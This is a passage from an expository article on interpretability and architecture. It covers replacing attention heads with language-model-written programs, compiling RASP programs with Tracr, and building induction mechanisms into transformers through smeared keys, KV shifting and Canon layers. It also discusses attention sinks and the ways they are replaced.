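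That block also explains why the response of some related curve neurons repeats every 180° instead of every 360°. The network contains both a signal that varies as cos θ, which distinguishes a curve from the same curve turned upside down, and one that varies as cos 2θ, which does not. Those neurons respond to the second. Someone building the circuit now might therefore write one component that outputs the orientation as a few continuous numbers. This would be simpler than ten overlapping detectors and arguably closer to what the network represents, but it would need an adapter because the later layers take the ten neurons' outputs as input.

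Researchers also need to check the host network before replacing part of it. Gorton found that a widely used PyTorch version of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in a normalisation layer, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. Even a perfect curve detector could have looked faulty when tested in that version.

### Programs that predict where a head attends

Attention heads have no obvious counterpart to a set of curves drawn at every angle, and even a small language model has hundreds of heads. Hayes and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write programs that take a sentence as input and output an estimate Â of a head's attention weights A.

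For each head, they recorded A on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They kept the top 2.5% of attention weights, wrote them out as pairs of words with numbers attached, and asked Claude for a Python function that would reproduce the pattern on new sentences. After scoring the function, they showed Claude its best and worst cases and asked for one revision. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150.

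The score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A(i,j), Â(i,j)) / Σ max(A(i,j), Â(i,j))

For example, a program for an attention head reading "The cat sat" could follow the rule "always attend to the first word". Each row of its attention matrix shows where one word attends.

| Attention from | Head: "The" | Head: "cat" | Head: "sat" | Program: "The" | Program: "cat" | Program: "sat" |
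|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller values in each pair of cells add up to 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. The larger ones add up to 1.0 + (1.0 + 0.2) + (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.6. The IoU is 2.4/3.6, or about 0.67.

Because every row adds up to 1, IoU = s/(2 − s), where s is the share of attention that the head and the program place identically. Here s is 0.8. An IoU of 0.79 corresponds to an s of about 88%, so IoU is a stricter measure than s.

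The score is lenient in another respect, because it counts every position equally. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95 of 100 positions and copies from an earlier mention of a name at the other five. The rule "always attend to the first token" would miss everything useful the head does and still score 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. This is a real risk for these models. First-token programs fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama-3B that mostly attend to the first token occasionally do something else.

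The average scores were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, all well above those for random and uniform patterns. (An appendix to the same paper gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.) The fit was much worse for BERT, an older model whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

These averages use the best program for each head from the model's whole library, which was hardly ever the one Claude had written for that head. In TinyLlama, a different program scored higher for 99.9% of heads, and using the best program raised the average IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also shows that the program Claude wrote for a particular head usually described it poorly, and that the good scores came from later matching heads to a library of mostly simple patterns. This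 is not a serious problem for building a component, since a program that fits is usable whichever head it was written for, but it makes the programs less convincing as accounts of what distinguishes one head from another.

### Putting the programs in

To test the programs as replacements, the researchers ran each model with Â in place of A, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, equivalent to going from 10 to 11.6.

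The perplexity test used the same kind of stories from which Claude had derived the programs. To test the models on different text, Hayes and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, physical and social common sense, and cause and effect. Programs could replace 30–40% of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy. But each score is based on 200 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a modest loss on one benchmark could easily go unnoticed.

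The paper concludes that programs can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads, but its controls don't support so strong a claim.

One control gave each head a program from the wrong category, for example a grammatical rule for a head that attends by position. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. With a quarter of them replaced, Llama-3B scored 26% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions for which guessing gives about 25%. An arbitrary program is therefore not an adequate substitute for a head's attention pattern. All three models failed the researchers' check that programs in different categories produce different patterns, so some of the "wrong" programs would have resembled the right one. This probably made the control milder than intended.

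The other control, deleting the same heads, did far less harm than a wrong program. This makes sense because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream, while a head with a wrong pattern keeps adding content from the wrong words. A good program therefore has to beat deletion, which is much harder than beating a wrong program.

On the multiple-choice questions, replacing heads with programs had almost the same effect as deleting them, until about half the heads were replaced or deleted in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The 30–40% result for GPT-2 falls entirely inside that range, as does much of the result for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads replaced first are largely attention sinks, which attend to the first token and contribute little. A program that attends to the first token describes such a head correctly, but the models could answer these questions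 about as well without the head. In some models, accuracy improved slightly at low levels of replacement, which the researchers say may be a side effect of removing heads.

The perplexity results are more favourable. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested, so they preserved something that the benchmarks were too coarse to detect. TinyLlama's programs beat deletion only after the first quarter of heads, so the best evidence that the programs do something useful comes from the later replacements, where the fit is worse, and from simple stories of the kind Claude had already seen. Replacing only the heads whose deletion hurts the model would be a fairer test of the method.

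### What stays learned

Even a perfect program would rebuild only part of a head, because it supplies the attention pattern A and keeps the learned matrix W. In GPT-2, the matrices that determine where a head attends are the same size as those that determine what it moves, so the program replaces half of the head's weights. If its rule is "attend from the verb to its subject", an overseer learns that information moves from the subject to the verb, but would have to study W to learn whether that information is the subject's number, its identity or something else. For the curve detectors, by contrast, Olah set the weights of the whole chain from the first layer up.

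The programs also read the text directly instead of the residual stream. This makes them easy to run and inspect outside the model, but a head replaced by one cannot use anything that earlier layers have computed. For example, Section 2's fact-fetching heads in Gemma attend less to names that the model does not recognise. A text-only program could reproduce that behaviour only if it included its own list of the names the model recognises. Its attention pattern also would not change if someone steered the model at an earlier layer, so a replaced head can respond correctly to ordinary text but wrongly to an intervention.

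The programs may also leave some of the difficulty to the software they call. Claude could use spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parsers are trained models. A line of code that uses spaCy to find the subject of a sentence is readable, but the parser finds it using learned weights that the reader of the program can't see. The curve program doesn't depend on learned weights in this way.

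### Compiling a program into weights

One can also translate a program into a network, instead of writing a program to replace part of one. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a language for writing such programs. According to *Tracr-Injection* (2025), its original purpose was to establish which algorithms a transformer could implement in principle. RASP has two main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Select-aggregate operations choose which positions to read from and combine their values, as an attention head does.

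Sorting is a good example, and Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, print a RASP program for it. To sort the numbers 3, 1, 2:

1. For each number, select all the smaller ones and count them. This gives 2, 0 and 1.
2. Treat each count as the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0.
3. At each position, select the number whose place matches that position and copy it. This gives 1, 2, 3.

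If the list contains duplicates, the program first adds a small amount to each number, with larger amounts for later positions, so that no two are equal. Most programmers would not sort a list this way, but RASP has no loop for swapping neighbouring items, so a RASP program has to use a method that works on all positions at once.

Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, the compiler for such programs. It represents the program as a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block. According to Smolensky and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, the compiler then sorts the blocks into alternating layers so that no operation runs before the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own labelled dimensions in the residual stream, so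 a reader can point to the dimensions that hold "number of smaller items" in the finished model and know that nothing else uses them.

This is the most complete form of hard-coding, and it is useful for testing interpretability tools because the right answer is known in advance. *TracrBench* offers 121 such programs, written by GPT-4. The approach leaves most of the problem unsolved for large language models, because somebody must already have the algorithm, and nobody has a RASP program for deciding whether a name is familiar. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points to two further restrictions: variables must take values from a fixed set of categories, and attention must either select a position or ignore it. The heads of a trained model spread their attention in graded amounts, as in the table above. Tracr's output also omits the normalisation step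 that ordinary language models apply throughout.

Another obstacle to adding a compiled part to an existing model is that Tracr keeps its variables on separate dimensions, while a trained model's features overlap. The part would need a translator at its input and another at its output. *Tracr-Injection* avoids writing these by hand by training a pre-trained language model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal values of a compiled program. The developers choose the algorithm, but training again determines how the weights carry it out, so someone has to verify that the model learned the program and not merely its outputs. Another line of work constrains a transformer during training so that its weights can always be converted into a valid program. Developers then don't have to write the algorithm, but they have to train a restricted architecture from scratch.

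### Getting the program out of a small network

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried to recover, as code, the algorithms that recurrent networks had already learned. These networks read their input one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. As Hayes and colleagues summarise the method, it converts the network into a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them, and then searches for simple formulas that express those rules in Python. For example, a network that has learned to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", however many numbers its hidden state contains. It also needs only one rule, which is to switch states when the next digit is 1. Once someone has found the two states, they can replace the network with a line of code.

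That depends on the task having a small number of exact states. A language model's residual stream holds many features at once, in graded amounts, and there is no reason to expect it to settle into a short list of exact states. Michaud and colleagues left transformers and larger networks as open problems.

Language models can now also write weights directly, which removes much of the labour that made the curve detectors hard to build. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a 9 × 9 board and an empty network with 1.48 million parameters. Without training or running the network, Claude wrote weights that won 85–94% of games against each of three trained, fairly weak opponents. It also repaired a network for a simple driving task, raising its success rate from 0% to 100% in one edit. Every network it wrote or repaired for such control tasks implemented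 a textbook method.

Claude was less reliable at reading weights. In 15 attempts, it was given the middle layers of small language models trained on Python, romanised Japanese or English. Its list of copying heads included the correct one every time, but it also named English as the training language every time, even for the models trained on Python or Japanese. It could recognise a mechanism with a known structure, but it guessed when the answer depended on the training data.

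Kundu also tried a working language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often fails at mathematics because it repeats its reasoning until it runs out of space. In an earlier study, GPT-6 Astra had traced the looping to one direction written by two feed-forward layers and removed that direction, which raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% without changing that direction. It adjusted the final normalisation step, which made the model's choice of words more random and by itself brought the score to about 21%, and it changed the probabilities of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Since edits to different parts of the network produced similar improvements, a builder who gets the right behaviour from a handwritten change still has to find out which mechanism the change acted on.

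## Building in the wiring: induction heads and shifted keys

Building in a mechanism's wiring avoids writing its weights by hand. The best-studied case is induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier text. Their circuit has to link each token to the one before it, and an ordinary transformer needs an attention head in an earlier layer to do this.

### The circuit on four words

Suppose a text begins "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", and treat each word as one token. A model with induction heads raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next, because it followed "Mrs" last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

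1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends to the position before it and adds a record of "Mrs" to the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now holds both the word itself and the word that preceded it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes its query from the final "Mrs" and its keys from the records of preceding words. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley".
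3. The induction head copies the word at that position into the stream at the final "Mrs", which makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction.

The rule is the same whatever the two words are. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where no memorised phrase can help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and its output must raise that following token's probability. The rule also produces predictable mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had formed induction heads.

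A one-layer model has no earlier layer to record the preceding word. Keys come straight from the token vectors, so the key at "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs". The head could attend to the first "Mrs" instead, but it would copy only "Mrs", because no position can hold information about words that come later.

A large enough one-layer model can work around this by collecting most of the text at one position and using the feed-forward layer to process it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that a one-layer transformer needed vectors of 128 numbers for a task of copying from 500 tokens, while a two-layer one needed only 16.

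### Mixing each key with the previous one

Olsson and colleagues tested their account by supplying the missing link. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at position j − 1:

k(j) → s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. At s = 1 the head is ordinary, and at s = 0 its key at "Dursley" is the key for "Mrs", which the previous-token head would otherwise have provided.

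To follow the effect over training, they measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this gap grows abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appear during the same period. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their gap stays small.

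With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the improvement they had lacked, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence that induction heads cause the improvement than the fact that the two appear at the same time, since both might have followed from something broader, such as the model learning to combine its layers. One-layer models have no layers to combine, yet they improved once they had the link to the previous token.

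The experiment is less informative about large models. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, but they leave open whether bigger models add other mechanisms or switch to different ones later in training. Smearing also makes every key depend on a pair of tokens, and a head could use that pair for something other than induction. Olsson and colleagues have more direct evidence for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminates almost all of the improvement.

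### Shifting keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, turned the same idea into a component for practical models. For each head, they shift the keys K and values V by one position and mix the shifted copies with the originals:

K̂ = α₁K + α₂·Shift(K)

V̂ = β₁V + β₂·Shift(V)

output = softmax(QK̂ᵀ/σ)·V̂·W

Here Q holds the queries, W is the head's output matrix, and σ is a scaling constant. The usual mask still stops each token from attending to later ones. Shift moves every entry one position later and fills the first position with zeros. Training sets the numbers α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂. With α₁ = β₁ = 1 and α₂ = β₂ = 0, this is ordinary attention.

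Giving "Dursley" the key of "Mrs" has the same effect as leaving the keys alone and using "Dursley" as the value for the first "Mrs", but it doesn't use any later text. Changing the value would put the word from position 2 into position 1, where the model must predict that word without seeing it.

Xu and colleagues prove that one layer is enough. They define ideal induction as a weighted average of earlier words, in which the weight on the word at position s is proportional to

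exp( x(L)·x(s − 1)/σ − m|L − s| )

where x(L) is the vector for the current word and m is a small penalty for distance. A word gets a large weight if the word before it matches the current one. A single shifted head reproduces this function exactly with vectors of the original width d. The proof simply sets α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 and β₂ = 0, with the identity matrix for every projection. The best matching construction they cite for an ordinary transformer takes two layers and width 2d, and it only approximates the function. These are both constructions, so they don't prove that an ordinary transformer really needs twice the width.

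The four-word text shows the difference. Let each word be a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the vectors for other words. Use identity projections, ignore the distance penalty, and multiply the scores by 5 so that the softmax strongly favours a match. The query is the final "Mrs".

| Position | Value | Ordinary key | Score | Weight | Shifted key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
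| 1 | Mrs | Mrs | 5 | 0.497 | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Dursley | Dursley | 0 | 0.003 | Mrs | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | met | met | 0 | 0.003 | Dursley | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Mrs | Mrs | 5 | 0.497 | met | 0 | 0.007 |

The ordinary head gives "Mrs" a weight of 0.993, so it would predict "Mrs Mrs". The shifted head gives "Dursley" a weight of 0.980. An equal mix of the two keys isn't enough in this example, because "Dursley" gets a weight of 0.32 and the two positions holding "Mrs" get 0.65 between them. Training still has to move α₁ and α₂ most of the way to the induction setting.

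### Results in small and large models

Xu and colleagues first trained small models, of about 20 million parameters, on random sequences that follow the induction rule. An ordinary one-layer model learned the task poorly, while an ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned it perfectly. The shifted model learned much faster than the two-layer model, with half as many parameters. Adding two more ordinary layers didn't speed up learning.

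They also tested whether the models could memorise which token follows a particular pair. Shifting the keys neither helped nor hurt, which makes it less likely that the shift helps with induction only because it helps with neighbouring tokens in general. However, an ordinary one-layer transformer can already learn such triples, so there was little room for improvement.

They trained language models from scratch with and without the shift. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the shift raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it raised the average from 38.1 to 38.8. After 340 billion tokens, the shifted 2.9-billion-parameter model had already matched the ordinary model's final average. The shift adds only four numbers per key-value pair, so the two models are almost exactly the same size.

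Most of these were single runs on private data, and individual benchmark scores fluctuated between checkpoints. The best evidence that the benefit isn't luck is that a shifted 1.5-billion-parameter model had lower training loss than the ordinary version with all five random seeds. Some of the benefit may come from more stable training instead of induction. At a very high learning rate, the ordinary model's training broke down with every seed, while the shifted model's did not. The 2.9-billion-parameter models used a fairly high learning rate, which Xu and colleagues think partly explains why the gap in training loss was larger at that size.

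### What training did with the shift

Each shifted head has only four new numbers, so it is easy to see how training has set them. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of these numbers, one for each key-value pair. Xu and colleagues counted how often the current token had a larger weight than the previous one.

| | Current value weighted more | Previous value weighted more |
|---|---|---|
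| **Current key weighted more** | 50 | 9 |
| **Previous key weighted more** | 17 | 52 |

Induction needs the previous token's key with the current token's value, and only 17 of the 128 pairs mainly use that combination. Their random starting values would have put about 32 pairs in each of the four combinations, so on balance training moved pairs away from the induction setting. In 102 pairs, the key and value come mainly from the same token, as in ordinary attention. Of these, 52 mainly use the previous token for both, which is effectively ordinary attention shifted back one position.

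Seventeen pairs could still be enough, because a single working induction head can copy any repeated sequence. The weights also show only which tokens a head could combine, so a pair with the right settings might do something else. A more direct test of whether the trained model uses the shift for induction would be to score every head on repeated random tokens, then set α₂ and β₂ to zero and see what the model loses.

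One pair in layer 17 ended with α₁ = 0.08, α₂ = 0.43, β₁ = 0.34 and β₂ = −0.15. Its keys come mostly from the previous token, as in induction, but it also subtracts some of the previous token's value. In the four-word example, it would add "Dursley" and subtract "Mrs", promoting the continuation and discouraging a repeat of the word it had just matched. The designers had not planned this. Restricting the numbers to between 0 and 1 in a smaller model, which rules out subtraction, did not improve learning.

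### Short convolutions and Canon layers

A short convolution extends the same connection to a few more tokens. It replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the vectors just before it, usually with separate weights for each coordinate. The architectures H3 and Mamba and a transformer variant called Primer used short convolutions before KV shifting was proposed. Most of these designs put the convolution inside the attention or recurrent part of a layer.

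Allen-Zhu adds such sums throughout the transformer and calls them Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at a delay:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀⊙h(t) + w₁⊙h(t − 1) + w₂⊙h(t − 2) + w₃⊙h(t − 3)

The symbol ⊙ means that each coordinate has its own weight. The full version inserts this sum before attention, inside attention on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward layer, and inside the feed-forward layer. With this sum, a one-layer transformer does the 500-token copying task using vectors of only 16 numbers, as a two-layer transformer does without it.

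But copying accounts for little of the benefit. In one synthetic task, a model reads a shuffled list of links between items and has to name the item k steps from a starting point without writing down the steps between. An ordinary transformer trained on chains of up to eight steps scored almost zero on four-step chains, while one with Canon layers scored above 50% on eight-step chains. Saving one attention layer on the basic lookup can't explain such a large difference. In some runs the two models learned one-step lookups at nearly the same rate, and the model with Canon layers did better only on longer chains. Putting Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of that advantage.

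Allen-Zhu argues that a model learns long chains by building on shorter ones, and that training has to keep adjusting the features at earlier tokens as the model does so. Canon layers give those adjustments a direct path to nearby tokens at every depth. On this account, an ordinary transformer could eventually learn the same chains, but more slowly. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights improved performance considerably, which suggests that the connection itself matters more than what the model learns to send through it.

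Canon layers can also serve some of the function of position encoding. Transformers usually use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. Without any position encoding, the model failed nearly all of the synthetic tasks. Adding Canon layers made it perform about as well as a model with both Canon layers and rotary encoding, even though Canon layers weren't designed to mark position. So in both studies that examined how models use the connection, they used it mostly for something other than induction.

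### Canon layers in larger models

In a follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports training transformers with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average on 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 66.9 to 67.7, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 60.6 to 62.4. The model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. In the latest implementation, the full set of layers makes each training step 2–3% longer.

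The earlier study found no clear benefit in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, where the difference was smaller than the variation between random seeds. The larger runs used more tokens and better data, and either could have made the difference visible. The Canon models in this comparison also apply rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

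This matters for the most striking result, in which the models had to retrieve a person's birth year from five statements scattered through unrelated text. A head that matched only the last few words, "was born in the year of", would find five candidates, so the model also has to match the name. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. But at that length the whole prompt can exceed the 4,096 tokens used in training, and rotary encoding often works poorly beyond the training length, so reducing rotary encoding may account for much of the improvement. At 8 billion parameters with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, which fits comfortably within the training length, both versions scored above 97%.

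The follow-up also shows how a missing short connection can distort other comparisons. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet are alternatives to attention that use less compute and compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate rule for updating that memory, and it scored up to 1.1 points higher on the benchmark average. Once both had Canon layers, they were within 0.3 points of each other. Much of the elaborate rule's apparent benefit may therefore have come from mixing neighbouring tokens. A fair test of any rebuilt component should also give the baseline a simple link between neighbouring tokens.

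Two large open models from 2026 use short convolutions. The first is Inkling, released by Thinking Machines in July, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. Raschka, who compares model architectures, notes that Inkling has short convolutions in every block. According to Allen-Zhu, Inkling applies them to keys and values, and the second model, a 535-billion-parameter model from the Marin project, applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers before these are added to the residual stream. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) says that Inkling-Small has the same architecture, and describes the convolution as a way to free attention and the feed-forward experts from handling local information. Engram, a lookup table for names and set phrases, also contains a short convolution.

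Inkling shows that developers are willing to use this connection at very large scale, but it doesn't show how much the connection contributes at that scale. Thinking Machines says it departed from the usual design for efficiency and long-context performance, which is a different purpose from making a circuit easier to find.

### What an induction part leaves out

Induction predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it before. Few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, often requires an answer that isn't in the prompt. If the examples pair words with their opposites, the model has to produce the opposite of a new word, which it can't copy from the prompt.

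Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased. A large increase means the head carries information about the task.

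Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, the kind that helps to represent the task. The top 2% on each score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores are still correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it substantially.

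This doesn't contradict the smeared-key experiment, because Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads damaged that measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. A builder who wants a component for "learning from context" therefore has to decide which of the two abilities it should provide. Xu and colleagues' scores suggest that shifting keys doesn't especially help with examples. It raised the 2.9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 3.6 points with five worked examples in the prompt and by 4.0 points with none.

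Induction may nevertheless help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had strong induction scores earlier in training, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, though some function-vector heads never showed much induction. If they are right, freezing a head as a copier could prevent it from becoming more useful. Supplying only the link to the previous token avoids that risk because training can still change how the head uses it.

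### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that when researchers build their own understanding of a problem into an AI system, general methods that make better use of computation repeatedly overtake it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, the built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added structure can get in the way of methods that scale. His argument implies that a large enough model with enough data will form the induction circuit without help, as ordinary transformers do early in training, and that any benefit from building it in will shrink.

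The usual reply is that shifted keys build in only a connection. A hard-coded copier would contain a researcher's theory of how to use context, whereas a shifted head becomes ordinary attention if training sets α₂ and β₂ to zero. Canon layers can likewise pass the stream through unchanged if training sets their weights to zero. Trained models kept these connections and used them in ways their designers had not intended, so their use was still learned. Sutton himself noted that modern vision networks keep the general idea of convolution while discarding hand-designed features. Allen-Zhu's case for choosing connections carefully is that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", meaning that a network may be able to represent a computation and still take very long to learn it.

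The evidence is mixed on whether these benefits shrink as models grow. For transformers, Canon layers showed no sign of a decline, saving 25%, 32% and 28% of training tokens at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For gated linear attention, which already had a short convolution, the saving fell from 62% to 40% to 24%. The benefit of KV shifting also fell, from 2.1 points at 2.9 billion parameters to 0.8 at 19 billion, but the larger model trained on less than half as many tokens and at a lower learning rate, so size may not be the reason. All of these models are much smaller than Inkling.

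The reply also has a drawback for anyone who wants a readable component. As training gets more freedom to change a connection, a reader can learn less from the connection's name about how the model uses it. KV shifting adds only 512 numbers to the 2.9-billion-parameter model, few enough to read them all, which let Xu and colleagues see that most heads had not adopted the induction setting. A full set of Canon layers adds more than five million numbers to an 8-billion-parameter model.

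## Replacing a learned workaround: attention sinks, gates and registers

An ordinary attention head has no built-in way to do nothing. Trained models compensate with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Developers have built the missing option into models in several ways. Attention to a sink is easy to measure, so they can check whether the sinks disappear once a model has the new component.

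### How a head comes to do almost nothing

A head turns its scores into attention weights with a softmax. If z(j) is the score for token j, its weight is

A(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so a head that detects something rare, such as an unclosed bracket, still attends to other tokens when the text has none. If four tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds an average of their contents to the residual stream even though none of it is relevant.

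Trained models avoid this by giving one token, usually the first, a high score and a value vector close to zero, so attending to it adds very little. In the example below, the first token always scores 5 and its value is exactly zero. In the second case, the third token is the bracket the head attends to, and it scores 9.

| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Total weight on tokens 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
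| No bracket: score | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| No bracket: weight | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Bracket: score | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | |
| Bracket: weight | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.982 |

Without a bracket, the head's output shrinks to 2% of what it would be if the first token were absent. With one, the output is almost at full strength. The sink therefore acts as a gate, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also describes it. If S is the sum of exp(z(k)) over the other tokens, the head outputs its usual weighted average of those tokens multiplied by

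g = S / (S + exp(z(sink)))

Punctuation and words that carry little meaning, such as "the", can also be sinks, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In one 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer. Very simple programs can imitate so many heads because sinks receive much of the attention.

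### Massive activations and overwritten patches

For this to work, the first token needs a high score whatever the text is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models achieve this:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text and push its vector towards one particular direction.
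2. An early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies that direction and writes huge values, often in the thousands, into a few coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers call these massive activations.
3. The values persist in the stream until a layer near the end cancels them.
4. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The huge coordinates swamp the rest, which makes the first token look almost identical in every text, and heads can learn to match that one fixed pattern.

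In each of the seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

However, models can also form sinks without relying on massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads with a sink, only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting a learned bias in GPT-2's queries to zero drastically weakens its sinks. Because models produce sinks in different ways, a builder should copy what the sink does for the head.

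Vision transformers have a similar workaround. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, alongside a class token that represents the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In its largest version, most patches had vectors of length 100 or less, but 2.37% had vectors longer than 150. These outliers were mostly patches of plain background that looked like their neighbors.

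The model had overwritten what those patches originally held. A linear classifier could identify an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. But a classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a single outlier patch, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

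### A sink value that belongs to no token

The smallest change is to the softmax itself. In 2023, Miller proposed adding a constant to its denominator so that a head's weights could all approach zero, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI lets training set that constant separately for each head:

A(j) = exp(z(j)) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(z(k)))

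*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the share of attention that goes to exp(s) belongs to no token, and that the model discards it without rescaling the other weights. With s = 5 and four tokens that all score 0, the four weights add up to 0.026, and no real token has to be the sink. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says this lets a head attend to no token, but it doesn't compare the model with one that lacks the sink value.

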